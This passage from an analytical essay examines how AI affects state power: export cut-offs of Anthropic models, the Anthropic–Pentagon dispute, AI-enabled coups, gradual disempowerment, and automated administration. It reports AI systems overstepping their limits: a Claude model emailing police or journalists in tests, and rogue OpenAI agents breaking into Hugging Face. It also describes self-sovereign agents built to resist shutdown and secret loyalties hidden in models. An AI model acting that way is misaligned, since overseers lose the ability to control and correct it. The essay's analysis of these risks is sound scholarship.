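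The government could still have had reason to worry. Anthropic said that no safeguards could be perfect, and that someone would probably find a way around most of Fable's eventually. The public would then have a model that Anthropic considered better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic answered that it combined several safeguards with monitoring so that it could detect and stop a serious attack quickly. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules. It also argued that no company could release a new frontier model under the standard applied to Fable.

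Access came back in stages. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let a list of organisations, all American, use Mythos 5 again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he kept the right to change the list "at any time". He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, 19 days after the order. Foreign organisations that had been promised Mythos had to wait while Anthropic and the government discussed who should get it.

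As concessions, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. It promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and set aside computing power for government research. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that the company had also agreed to work with the government on standards for future models, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The order also affected companies that had received no such order. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners that the administration had approved. Kessler told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to use against them if they did not cooperate.

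### How much the June case proves

Woodward and Rogoyski call the countries that host frontier developers (in practice, the United States and China) "producer states" and the rest "dependent states". In their view, the June order demonstrated a risk to dependent states that had until then been theoretical. They note that allied users had no notice and no remedy under their contracts. It seems beyond dispute that a producer state can withdraw a model from its allies in a few hours, even if the company that made it objects.

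The case is weak evidence of how much harm a cut-off would do, because the two models had been on sale for only three days. Few organisations could have come to depend on them, and customers could go back to Opus 4.8 or to another company's model. In the measure above, both c and t were small for most users. Losing a model that had run a country's tax office for two years would be much more serious. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that the danger lies mostly in the future.

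Washington used the cut-off to seek changes from Anthropic and demanded nothing from the allies that lost access. CEPA's article therefore goes further than the evidence when it concludes that the United States has shown AI access to be a tool of foreign policy. Still, the same order could be used as a threat. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes models, chips and data centres as new instruments of American influence, and says the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

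The June order was also unusually harmful to the United States itself, because American companies lost access to the models too. They lost it only because the order covered every foreigner, including those living in the United States. An order to close one foreign government's accounts would be much easier to obey and would not harm American users, so allies should take little comfort from the clumsiness of the June order.

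Foreign users might hope that an American court would stop the next cutoff. Commerce relied on export rules, but a person who uses Fable receives only its answers, not the model. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the export rules have treated cloud computing as a service outside their scope. Commerce's letter also cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia, China and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreigners. Commerce could answer that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the replies. According to the essay, this would probably not be enough, because the rules do not treat the mere possibility of extracting a technology as an export of it.

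A company had challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted it. But lawsuits usually take longer than 19 days, and Anthropic obeyed the order despite thinking it was wrong. Congress could also remove the doubt by bringing remote access to American technology under export control, and Rozenshtein notes that the House of Representatives had already passed a bill to do this in January.

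Customers' ability to leave is a firmer limit. Jonathan Iwry, a researcher at the Wharton School, told Nolan that acting alone might increase American leverage for a while but encourage allies to depend less on American AI later. Chinese models already give some of them an alternative. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and the United States cannot restrict them through export controls. A country that switched to a service run from China would depend on a new foreign supplier, but it could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model and running it itself.

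Supply can also fail when no government intervenes. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that most frontier developers carry more debt relative to their income than companies in almost any other industry could. If a developer ran out of money, or retired an old model to save computing power, a foreign ministry could lose a model it relies on, much as it would under an export order.

### Ukraine's intelligence and a prosecutor's email

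In March 2025 the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it, days after Presidents Trump and Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House. It also blocked Ukrainian users from a service that supplied commercial satellite images. Ukraine relied on American intelligence to find targets and to warn of incoming missiles. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the pause to hitting a mule across the nose to get its attention. On 11 March Ukraine agreed to an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States restored the aid and the intelligence.

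The pause lasted about a week, less than half as long as the loss of Fable 5, but it was far more serious. Ukraine was at war, so each day without the intelligence could do it great harm, and no ally could replace American satellites in a week. The pause did Washington little harm at the time. While it lasted, Russian troops retook ground that Ukraine held in Russia's Kursk region, but they had already been advancing there, and it is hard to say how much the lost intelligence contributed. We also cannot be sure that the pause caused Ukraine to accept the ceasefire, since Kyiv had other reasons to repair relations. Still, the pause is the clearest recent example of what Krasner called coercion by a supplier.

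In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. The sanctions forbade American companies to provide services to him. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email account and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, though Microsoft acknowledged that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that ended with Khan's disconnection. Smith's statement and Khan's loss of his email are consistent if the court's own staff closed the account to protect everyone else's, but the public record does not show who closed it.

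Even on Microsoft's version, a man investigating possible war crimes lost his email because a foreign government had put his name on a list. Fear of breaking sanctions law was enough, without Washington sending Microsoft an order like the one Anthropic received. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. Office software has many substitutes, so this was more inconvenient than disastrous. Replacing a frontier model that a court or ministry had built its work around would probably be harder.

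### Anthropic against the Pentagon

In its dispute with the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, Anthropic wanted to limit what the government could do with its AI model, Claude. Federal contractors had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic won its own Pentagon contract in 2025, worth up to $200 million. According to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, the dispute began in talks about putting Claude on the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop all its restrictions except its bans on mass surveillance and autonomous lethal weapons.

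According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon argued that it must be free to use technology it has bought for any lawful purpose, and that a private seller should not decide how it conducts operations. This argument is serious because Anthropic is not elected, while voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law. A commander also has to know before a battle what a system will refuse to do.

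Anthropic considered the two uses unsafe, and a company can normally decline to sell its product for such uses. Requiring that a use be "lawful" also rules out only what the law prohibits, and legislators wrote most surveillance law before machines could read everything a government collected. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and at first the dispute looked like an ordinary failed negotiation.

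In late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic he might use the Defense Production Act to treat it as essential to national security, or label it a risk to the military's supply chain, unless it accepted all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He said the Pentagon itself would keep using Claude for up to six months while it switched to a replacement.

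Hegseth estimated that t, in the measure used above, was as much as six months, so the Pentagon could not stop using Claude at once. Losing a $200 million contract would not have hurt Anthropic much, since investors valued the company at $965 billion by June. A ban on dealing with military contractors was a far greater threat, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models and work for the Pentagon.

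The Pentagon made the designation formal in early March under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge it in two separate courts. A&O Shearman's *DoW And Anthropic Showdown Continues* (2026) reports that on 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspended the designation under one law, along with the wider bans, while the designation under the other law stayed in force. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic, calling the government's measures "illegal and baseless". She found that officials had meant to punish the company for criticising them in public. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she thought it made no sense to call a company a threat days after proposing to treat it as indispensable. She did not dispute that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

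On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it from doing things government users asked for. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that the two sides had disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an operation overseas. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that a defence system would "fail to engage" when it was needed. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought that Congress had written the law against sabotage by foreign enemies and that it did not fit an American company that was open about its limits.

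After the rulings, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but Anthropic had defeated the broader restrictions in California. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company was considering what to do next.

The two courts also described different kinds of control. Lin found that Anthropic could not remotely switch off models already running in national security systems, because it had no secret way into them. Katsas was concerned with refusals that the company had trained into the model. Together, these points show that a government does not fully control a model by running it on its own computers. Training still affects what the model will do, and the government may discover a refusal only when it asks for something new.

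### Whether suppliers are taking control of force from the state

Max Weber described how monarchs took control of the means of war from private holders. If a company runs an army's AI and decides what it may do, some of that control returns to private hands. States have always bought from private arms makers, but a company that runs a model for an army can refuse when the army tries to use it, whereas an arms maker cannot stop the army from firing a shell it has already sold.

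The best-known example involves Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In 2022 the Ukrainian government ordered a drone attack on the Russian fleet at Crimea, and its forces wanted to use Starlink to guide the drones. The service was not active there, and Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, feared a wider war and declined to turn it on, which blocked the operation.

Governments can still compel, license or replace their suppliers. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets an American president make companies put government orders first. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic but did not. The act is well suited to making a factory deliver tanks sooner. It is less clear whether it could force a company to retrain a model to do things the company objects to, and the engineers who would have to do the work could resign.

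Licensing worked better. Anthropic obeyed the June order within hours, although the order was legally doubtful and the company thought it mistaken. It then promised the government a larger role in future releases. This suggests that states can still control AI companies.

The US government has also been able to replace suppliers, though more slowly. In 2018 Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon turned to other companies and the project continued. By the time the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, it had signed similar contracts with Google, OpenAI and xAI. Chatham House reports that a presidential directive of 5 June 2026 required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their products. Any of these suppliers would therefore risk losing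 its contracts if it set limits as Anthropic did. The government has not entirely given up Anthropic's models, however. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations.

For the United States, the reply is mostly right. Washington has shown that it can withdraw its permission from companies that defy it, as Weber's definition requires. When rival models are only a few months apart in capability, the Pentagon can switch suppliers and lose little. A supplier's refusal would matter more if its model were far better than any other, or if all the leading companies refused the same thing.

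A dependent state has much weaker options. Ukraine could not give SpaceX orders, and no European government can license an American model or force its maker to keep supplying it. A dependent state can only look for a replacement, and the other suppliers of the most capable models are companies in the same two countries. Anthropic could demand the same two limits from a foreign army that it demanded from the Pentagon, and even if the army accepted them, the US government could still cut off its access.

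## Rule through AI systems instead of officials and soldiers

A government that owned all the AI it used would still have to decide how much of its work to hand over to AI. Every government so far has relied on officials to collect taxes and soldiers to hold territory. Because these people can refuse, rulers have to keep them reasonably content. A ruler who replaced them with AI systems might be able to ignore the public, but might also lose control because nobody could follow what the systems were doing.

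### The state as an artificial agent

The idea of the state as a machine is much older than computers. In *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes called the state an "Artificiall Man", which people build much as a clockmaker builds an automaton. Its officials are the joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that move them to do their duty. Urbanomic's *The State as Simulation* argues that Hobbes meant this literally and was describing an artificial intelligence with its own goals that works out how to reach them.

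The political theorist David Runciman developed the comparison in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that people handed much of their power to artificial agents, namely states and companies, long before computers existed. These agents outlive their members, make promises that bind people not yet born, and do things that no individual in them would have chosen. A national debt, for instance, belongs to the state and not to the ministers who borrowed the money.

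The political scientist Henry Farrell, who co-developed the idea of "weaponized interdependence", and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a related argument in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that bureaucracies, markets and AI models all make a complicated world manageable by discarding most of the detail, leaving a simplified version they call a coarse-graining. A tax office records a family as an income, an address and a number of children. A market reduces the growing and shipping of coffee to a price. A language model summarizes an enormous body of text and can produce new text on request. These simplifications all leave out things that matter to somebody. A model trained to do well on average tends to do worse on unusual cases, possibly without any indication that a case is unusual.

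An AI official would treat people as entries in a file, as human officials have done. But human officials have also refused orders and leaked secrets. In March 1920 rebel troops took Berlin and announced a new government under Wolfgang Kapp. Civil servants refused to carry out its orders, the central bank denied it money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked a secret history of the Vietnam War to newspapers. Courts can also jail officials for obeying criminal orders, which gives them a reason to refuse.

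AI models can also refuse orders, and occasionally they have gone further. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) describes tests in which the model, after being told to act boldly and seeing evidence of serious wrongdoing, sometimes emailed journalists or the police. But whoever trains a model can remove this behaviour from every future copy. Nobody can jail a model or stop its pay, so training would replace reward and punishment, which Hobbes called the nerves of the state. The person in charge of training would have more control over the staff than any king had.

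### Rulers who no longer need people

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, links forms of government to weapons. Armoured horsemen were expensive and favoured rule by a few. Guns made large numbers of ordinary men dangerous, so rulers had to win them over, and democracies could raise more money and more willing soldiers than autocracies could. The essay suggests that future wars will depend on information and mass-produced smart weapons, which even a very unpopular state might be able to make. Robot soldiers might carry out orders that human soldiers would balk at, and surveillance could make dissenters easy to find. Rulers could then easily ignore mass protest.

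The essay's historical premise is doubtful. One reader replied that longbows, pikes and guns had beaten mounted knights by about 1500, but democracy had not followed. Another argued that power went to skilled fighters, such as the heavy infantry of Athens, who were too numerous to ignore and rich enough to organise. On this view, an army that depends on skilled drone pilots has to keep a large class of young people on its side. The evidence that mass armies won their soldiers the vote is also weak. But the essay's conclusion can stand without a general law about weapons, as long as soldiers sometimes bring down a government by refusing to shoot and machines would not refuse.

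Readers of the essay argued longest about whether robots can hold territory. One insisted that the hard part of any occupation is getting people to accept the government, since a hostile population can sabotage mines and factories faster than machines can guard them. He made an exception for a ruler willing to kill or drive out the whole population. The essay's defenders think a government that wanted minerals and had no use for workers might do that. So the two sides disagree partly about robots and partly about how brutal a ruler would be.

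Robots have so far replaced soldiers only in small actions. In July 2025 a Ukrainian brigade said it had used only drones and ground robots to capture a Russian position and its defenders. But people steered the machines, and no army has come close to ruling a town this way.

The economic version of the argument comes from *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. The argument has four steps.

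1. States and companies look after people because people earn them money or can threaten their hold on power.
2. AI that can do most jobs will let states and companies earn money without people.
3. States that live off something other than their people's work tend to neglect them, as many oil states have done.
4. States and companies that live off AI will therefore stop investing in people, who will have lost the means to make them.

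Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one oil brings, because an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and has some reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out. They suggest that one sign of the curse would be a rich country relying on taxes from AI companies as heavily as oil states rely on oil, since it would then have much less need of its other taxpayers. Norway gets about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil, and Saudi Arabia about 75 per cent. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5 per cent of the average revenue of governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

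*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how someone could use AI to seize power. A coup normally needs many people to help and many more to stand aside. AI could do the helpers' work, which would let a few people, or even one, take over a country. The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at a developer could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the army and ministries later adopted, and that model might pass it on to models it helped build. Or a small group could have sole access to an AI far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion and hacking. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) imagines a company executive and a few trusted researchers with unrestricted use of a new model before anyone outside knows what it can do.

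### What oil states show

Of these arguments, the intelligence curse is the easiest to test, because many governments already depend on oil revenue. The political scientist Michael Ross reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) and found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. That supports the third step, but only for governments that were already authoritarian.

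Other researchers doubt that oil causes dictatorship. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argued in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that most studies had compared different countries over short periods. If oil-rich countries also differ from others in some lasting way, such as having a weak state, that difference could explain both their dictators and their reliance on oil. Haber and Menaldo instead tracked each country over time, using data that went back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil promoted dictatorship. Andersen and Ross replied that treating the whole period as one hides a change that began in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the oil, and from about 1980 the link between oil and dictatorship is clear in the data.

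If Andersen and Ross are right, it matters a great deal who collects the profits from AI. The American or Chinese government could tax its own AI companies heavily. A dependent state would be more like an oil producer of the 1950s, with the profits going to companies abroad. Its government would lose income tax from workers replaced by AI and get little in return. It might be poorer, but it would still have to bargain with its people for whatever taxes they could pay.

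Governments with similar oil wealth have also treated their people very differently. Drago and Laine describe Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which each had one ruler for decades and an income from natural resources of slightly more than $8,000 a head. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 deaths per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion and spent money on the public to keep his throne.

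Drago and Laine do not think the threat of revolt would restrain a ruler with advanced AI, because he could spot a rebellion early, put it down with drones, and take back any concessions once the danger had passed. They see more hope in the example of Norway, which shares its oil wealth widely. But Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials decades before it found oil. A commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway differs from poor resource-rich countries in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection to this one comparison is reasonable, but Drago and Laine also cite a wider study in which countries that were already fairly democratic when they discovered oil mostly stayed that way.

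The record of oil states therefore suggests that AI would help dictators stay in power more than it would turn democracies into dictatorships. This evidence is inconclusive, because even in the richest oil states people still staff the army, the police and the courts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likewise says that dictators have always needed other people to keep the state running.

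### Whom the machines would obey

The number of people a plot needs makes a great difference to its chances. Suppose that a coup needs n people, and that each has a chance r of refusing or talking in a way that stops it. The chance that nobody does is

(1 − r)ⁿ.

If r is 1 per cent and the plot needs 500 people, the chance that none of them stops it is 0.7 per cent. If AI cuts the number of people needed to ten, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

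Conspirators do not decide independently. The political scientist Naunihal Singh, who studied coups in Ghana, argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that most soldiers back whichever side they expect to win. This makes coups with many participants easier than the formula suggests. Copies of one AI model are even less independent, because they have the same training and will probably all respond to an order in the same way. If the model reliably refuses to fire on a parliament, a plotter can't win over a few units first, as he could with a human army. But if someone has removed that refusal, the whole force may obey the order.

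One remedy, proposed in *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025), is to require by law that AI agents, especially those governments use, refuse to break the law, whoever gives the order. This would stop the crudest plots, such as an order to arrest the supreme court. It would help less if the president and the court disagreed about what the law was. A ruler who controlled parliament could also change the law first. After the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act in 1933, Hitler could make laws by himself, and a law-following AI might well have obeyed them.

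Another remedy is to prevent any one person from commanding all the machines. A country could buy from several developers, leave some forces under regional governments, and require several institutions to approve any change to a military model's training or standing instructions. Developers can also add restrictions, as Anthropic did with Claude. But an army that needs many approvals is slow, and a small state may be unable to afford more than one system. A ruler who already controls the courts and the army is also unlikely to divide his power.

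A dictator may have a selfish reason to keep some human soldiers, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders or hackers could take over an automated army through hidden instructions or software flaws. A plotter might only need to bribe the engineer who updates the machines, whereas overthrowing a dictator with a hundred thousand soldiers requires winning many of them over.

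### When nobody is in charge

In all these arguments, someone gets what they want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which the people at the top also lose control, even though no AI rebels and nobody stages a coup.

They begin by claiming that economies, states and cultures currently serve human interests fairly well, despite their faults. People keep them that way partly on purpose, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. But these systems also serve people because they cannot run without human work and thought. This second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. So most economic activity consists of people working to meet other people's needs and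 wants.

AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A state that no longer needed workers, taxpayers or soldiers would lose little by ignoring them, and strikes and boycotts would matter less. Where an institution already gains from harming people, AI would help it do so more efficiently. Kulveit and colleagues add that when people lose influence over one system, they lose influence over others too. Voters might ask the state to protect their jobs, for example, but the companies replacing them would have more money to lobby the government and shape public opinion. If people's influence declined in every system, they could end up with no say in what happened or, in the worst case, unable to feed themselves.

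Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system to draft the budget. The drafts are better than the officials' own, so the minister stops asking for the officials' versions. Another AI system checks the drafts, because no official can read them fast enough. Neighbouring countries do the same, so insisting on slower human review would put her country at a disadvantage. Ten years later the minister still signs the budget and could refuse to, but nobody in the ministry could write another one or tell her what would happen if she refused.

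Kulveit and colleagues think governments would take such steps for ordinary reasons. AI administration would be cheaper and faster, and rivals would be using it. It would also appeal to leaders who want more control, since AI officials that worked as intended would not take bribes or build a following. The government might get better at most of its jobs, with less crime and shorter queues, which would make the loss of control harder to notice or campaign against.

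The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that people have worried too much about killer robots and too little about AI bureaucrats, which could decide who gets a loan, a job or a prison sentence for reasons that nobody can follow. He also doubts that dictators would benefit for long. The Roman emperor Tiberius withdrew to Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard, and for some years Sejanus largely ran the empire. An AI system that supplied all of a dictator's information would have the same kind of influence. To gain that influence in a democracy, it would also have to mislead courts, newspapers and opposition parties.

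In *Why do we need social singularity?*, the philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026) objects that people in these scenarios hardly react. Jedlička points out that *Gradual Disempowerment* contains plenty of feedback that makes matters worse and almost none that slows them down. Societies have usually fought over new technologies, and they respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. Even a sound bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expected AI to make them powerless might strike, riot or vote for a ban long before it did. Jedlička thinks the most serious disruption may come from such reactions as well as from advanced AI itself.

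He is right that the drift is not inevitable, but that doesn't mean resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that protest loses its force as the state comes to need people less. The two positions are compatible if timing matters. A general strike works while most of the economy still depends on the strikers, so people who object have a better chance early on, when the harm is still mostly a forecast.

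Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence even if every AI system obeyed its designers. Every company might have a perfectly obedient AI and still feel that it had to replace its staff because its competitors had. Another objection is that if everyone had a faithful AI adviser, the advisers could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise. This would help only if the advisers could get millions of people, or several governments, to act together, and we have no evidence yet about how good AI would be at that. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

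Farrell and Shalizi would probably find this picture too simple. They date the major loss of control to the Industrial Revolution, when markets and bureaucracies grew too large for anyone to direct and often operated without regard for people. They expect AI to solve some old problems of organisation, worsen others and add new ones. Their account is a good reason not to compare AI with an imaginary past in which voters ran everything. But the markets and ministries of the last two centuries needed human workers, and *Gradual Disempowerment* is about what happens when they no longer need them.

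### Automated administration so far

Governments were automating decisions long before language models, sometimes with terrible results. From 2015 to 2019, Australia used a scheme known as Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. A computer took a person's yearly income from the tax office, divided it evenly across the year's 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits, the formula gave her an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, and the government accused her of hiding income.

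Officials had previously checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. Under the new scheme the government sent about 20,000 letters a week, and people had to prove that they owed nothing, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. A federal judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

Many people could have stopped Robodebt. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected it in individual cases, but the government did not appeal, so no higher court considered it. The scheme continued until the government conceded a case in the Federal Court in November 2019. Senior officials had ignored warnings for years, which weakens the contrast between machines and officials who refuse, like the Berlin civil servants who brought down Kapp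 in four days. The formula was also simple enough for a tribunal member to see the mistake. A mistake in a language model's decision would be much harder to find, especially if the model gave a plausible explanation for the decision.

Governments' use of newer AI has grown quickly. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office found that the uses of AI reported by 11 federal agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Uses of generative AI, which produces text and images, rose from 32 to 282. These are counts of projects, so a program that summarises emails counts the same as one that helps decide who gets a benefit.

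The British government has published some of the more careful measurements. In a trial in late 2024, about 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft's Copilot assistant and reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. The Department for Business and Trade's evaluation of its own part of the trial found no robust evidence that the time saved had made staff more productive. Another tool, Consult, took about two hours and £240 to sort more than 50,000 responses to a water industry review by theme. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. In both cases the AI did clerical work, and officials decided what to do with the output.

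The US Department of Veterans Affairs came closer to letting AI decide in 2025, when, according to ProPublica, a software engineer on Elon Musk's cost-cutting team used a language model to pick out contracts that the department could cancel. The model read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and marked more than 2,000 for cancellation. It also misread the value of about 1,100, putting each at $34 million when some were worth only thousands. The department said that its staff reviewed the choices before cancelling anything. How well that review protected against mistakes depends on how long each reviewer had and whether they could safely disagree, and neither is public.

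Since January 2026, companies working for Medicare, the American health programme for older people, have used AI in six states to help review requests for certain treatments. Only a qualified clinician can refuse a request. But the companies receive a share of the money they save Medicare, so the clinician who can overrule the AI works for a firm that gains when treatment does not go ahead.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as the minister responsible for public contracts and promised that this would make them free of corruption. The president's decree put Rama in charge of setting up the virtual minister and overseeing its work. A government agency built Diella, and by December prosecutors were investigating the agency's leaders over suspected bid-rigging. Officials like those Diella was supposed to replace still controlled it, whatever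 work it was doing by then.

These cases are much closer to Robodebt than to a government without officials. In each, a person had formal authority to overrule the system. None involved an AI agent that ran a public office for long without supervision, and governments have published far more about assistants and sorting tools than about agents. By late 2026, models were much more capable than those in these trials, so the results are a poor guide to what agents could do now. They are better evidence that supervision can be weak even when the law requires it.

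### Agents outside any state's control

Some researchers expect AI agents that no government or company controls. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that works without supervision, earns enough to pay for its own computing, can move or copy itself so that no single company can easily shut it down, and adapts as conditions change.

*Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) uses "sovereign" in a narrower sense than the one applied to states, to mean a system that no single party can stop. Such an agent governs no territory or people, and no state recognises it. It would have its own property and no obvious person to sue, more like a criminal gang or an offshore company than a small country.

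A few experiments have some of these features. Truth Terminal, an AI that posted on social media, persuaded the investor Marc Andreessen to give it $50,000 in Bitcoin, and its fans later created a digital currency that was briefly worth $1 billion on paper. But Andreessen's money was a gift, not a wage, and the social media company could have closed the AI's account at any time. Hu and Rong also say that agents on a platform called Spore.fun hold their own digital money and keep running even if their creators want to stop them. This is some evidence that an agent can be hard to switch off, but it doesn't show that the agent could earn enough to keep running once people lost interest.

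Qu and colleagues admit that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite an AI that earned about $200 in a week from blog posts, and a test in which leading agents completed only 2.5 per cent of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the test result is out of date. But to support itself, an agent that can complete such projects would still have to find customers, keep them and make a profit month after month.

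The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face came closest to an escape. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, argues in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that the OpenAI agents involved had gone rogue but were not sovereign. Their weights never left OpenAI's computers, and the agents did not try to copy themselves or obtain other computers, so OpenAI could have cut their power. Ball still thinks self-sovereign agents are inevitable, and says he has met well-funded people who intend to release some on purpose. He would give each agent a permanent identity, so that honest ones could trade and banks could freeze the money of criminal ones. He opposes a complete ban because he thinks it would push all of them into crime.

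Ball gives good reasons to expect that somebody will try, but "inevitable" is too strong. As he says, a capable model is expensive to run, so an agent that stopped earning money would soon be unable to keep running. It also needs computers, and every computer is in some country whose police can seize it. An agent spread over many countries would be harder to stop. A government could shut down the copies on its own territory, but it would have to ask other governments to shut down the rest, as it already does with foreign hackers, and some governments would refuse.

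## What encryption can protect and what it cannot

If a computer's owner has encrypted the disk properly and kept the key secret, police who seize the computer cannot read the disk, even with more officers and faster machines. Encryption therefore helps a political unit keep its secrets, which is one of the four things it needs to defend itself. Some advocates think encryption could also let small groups stay independent of great powers.

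### The case that encryption favours the weak

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without a key, a secret number. Until the 1970s, strong encryption belonged almost entirely to governments. In the early 1990s, a group of programmers called the cypherpunks, many of them Californian libertarians, set out to write encryption software and give it to everyone. Tim May, one of the founders, wrote in *Crypto Anarchy and Virtual Communities* that encryption was freeing people from coercion by governments and by their neighbours, who could not identify them online.

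In *Cypherpunks* (2012), Julian Assange, who founded WikiLeaks, a site that publishes leaked documents, argued that people could create regions online that no state controls by encrypting what they send one another. He reasoned that encrypting information is easier than decrypting it without the key, and that a state cannot solve a mathematical problem with violence, however much it uses. In *How Cryptography Is a Key Weapon in the Fight against Empire States* (2013), a newspaper essay reprinted by TRANSCEND Media Service, he extended the argument to small states, which he said could use encryption against larger ones.

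When armies fight, the larger side usually wins. Ivan Vendrov notes in *The Transformer and the Hash* that the small societies that stayed free were mostly on islands or behind mountains. He quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who admires Switzerland and island states because they are easy to trade with but hard to invade. Vendrov thinks encryption could create a "digital Switzerland", in which people rent space in a large company's data centre but the company cannot read their data or control their programs. He admits that nobody has really managed this at scale.

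Encryption is cheaper than the walls that ruined Siena. A village council can use the same ciphers as the Pentagon at almost no cost, so a large tax base gives much less of an advantage. But encryption protects only data, so it cannot shield people, farms and factories as Switzerland's mountains do.

This may be why one prediction from the 1990s has failed so far. Some libertarians expected the rich to move their wealth into encrypted digital money that no tax office could reach, and governments to shrink as a result. Taxes in OECD countries averaged about 34 per cent of GDP in 2023, slightly more than in 2000. Governments can still tax the wages most people earn, because employers report them, and houses, because they cannot be moved abroad. Bitcoin also turned out to be less private than many users assumed. Garfinkel (2017) explains in *Recent Developments in Cryptography and Potential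 Long-Term Consequences* that Bitcoin records every payment publicly, so anyone who connects a pseudonym to a person can see all the payments that person has made or received under it.

### How hard it is to guess a key

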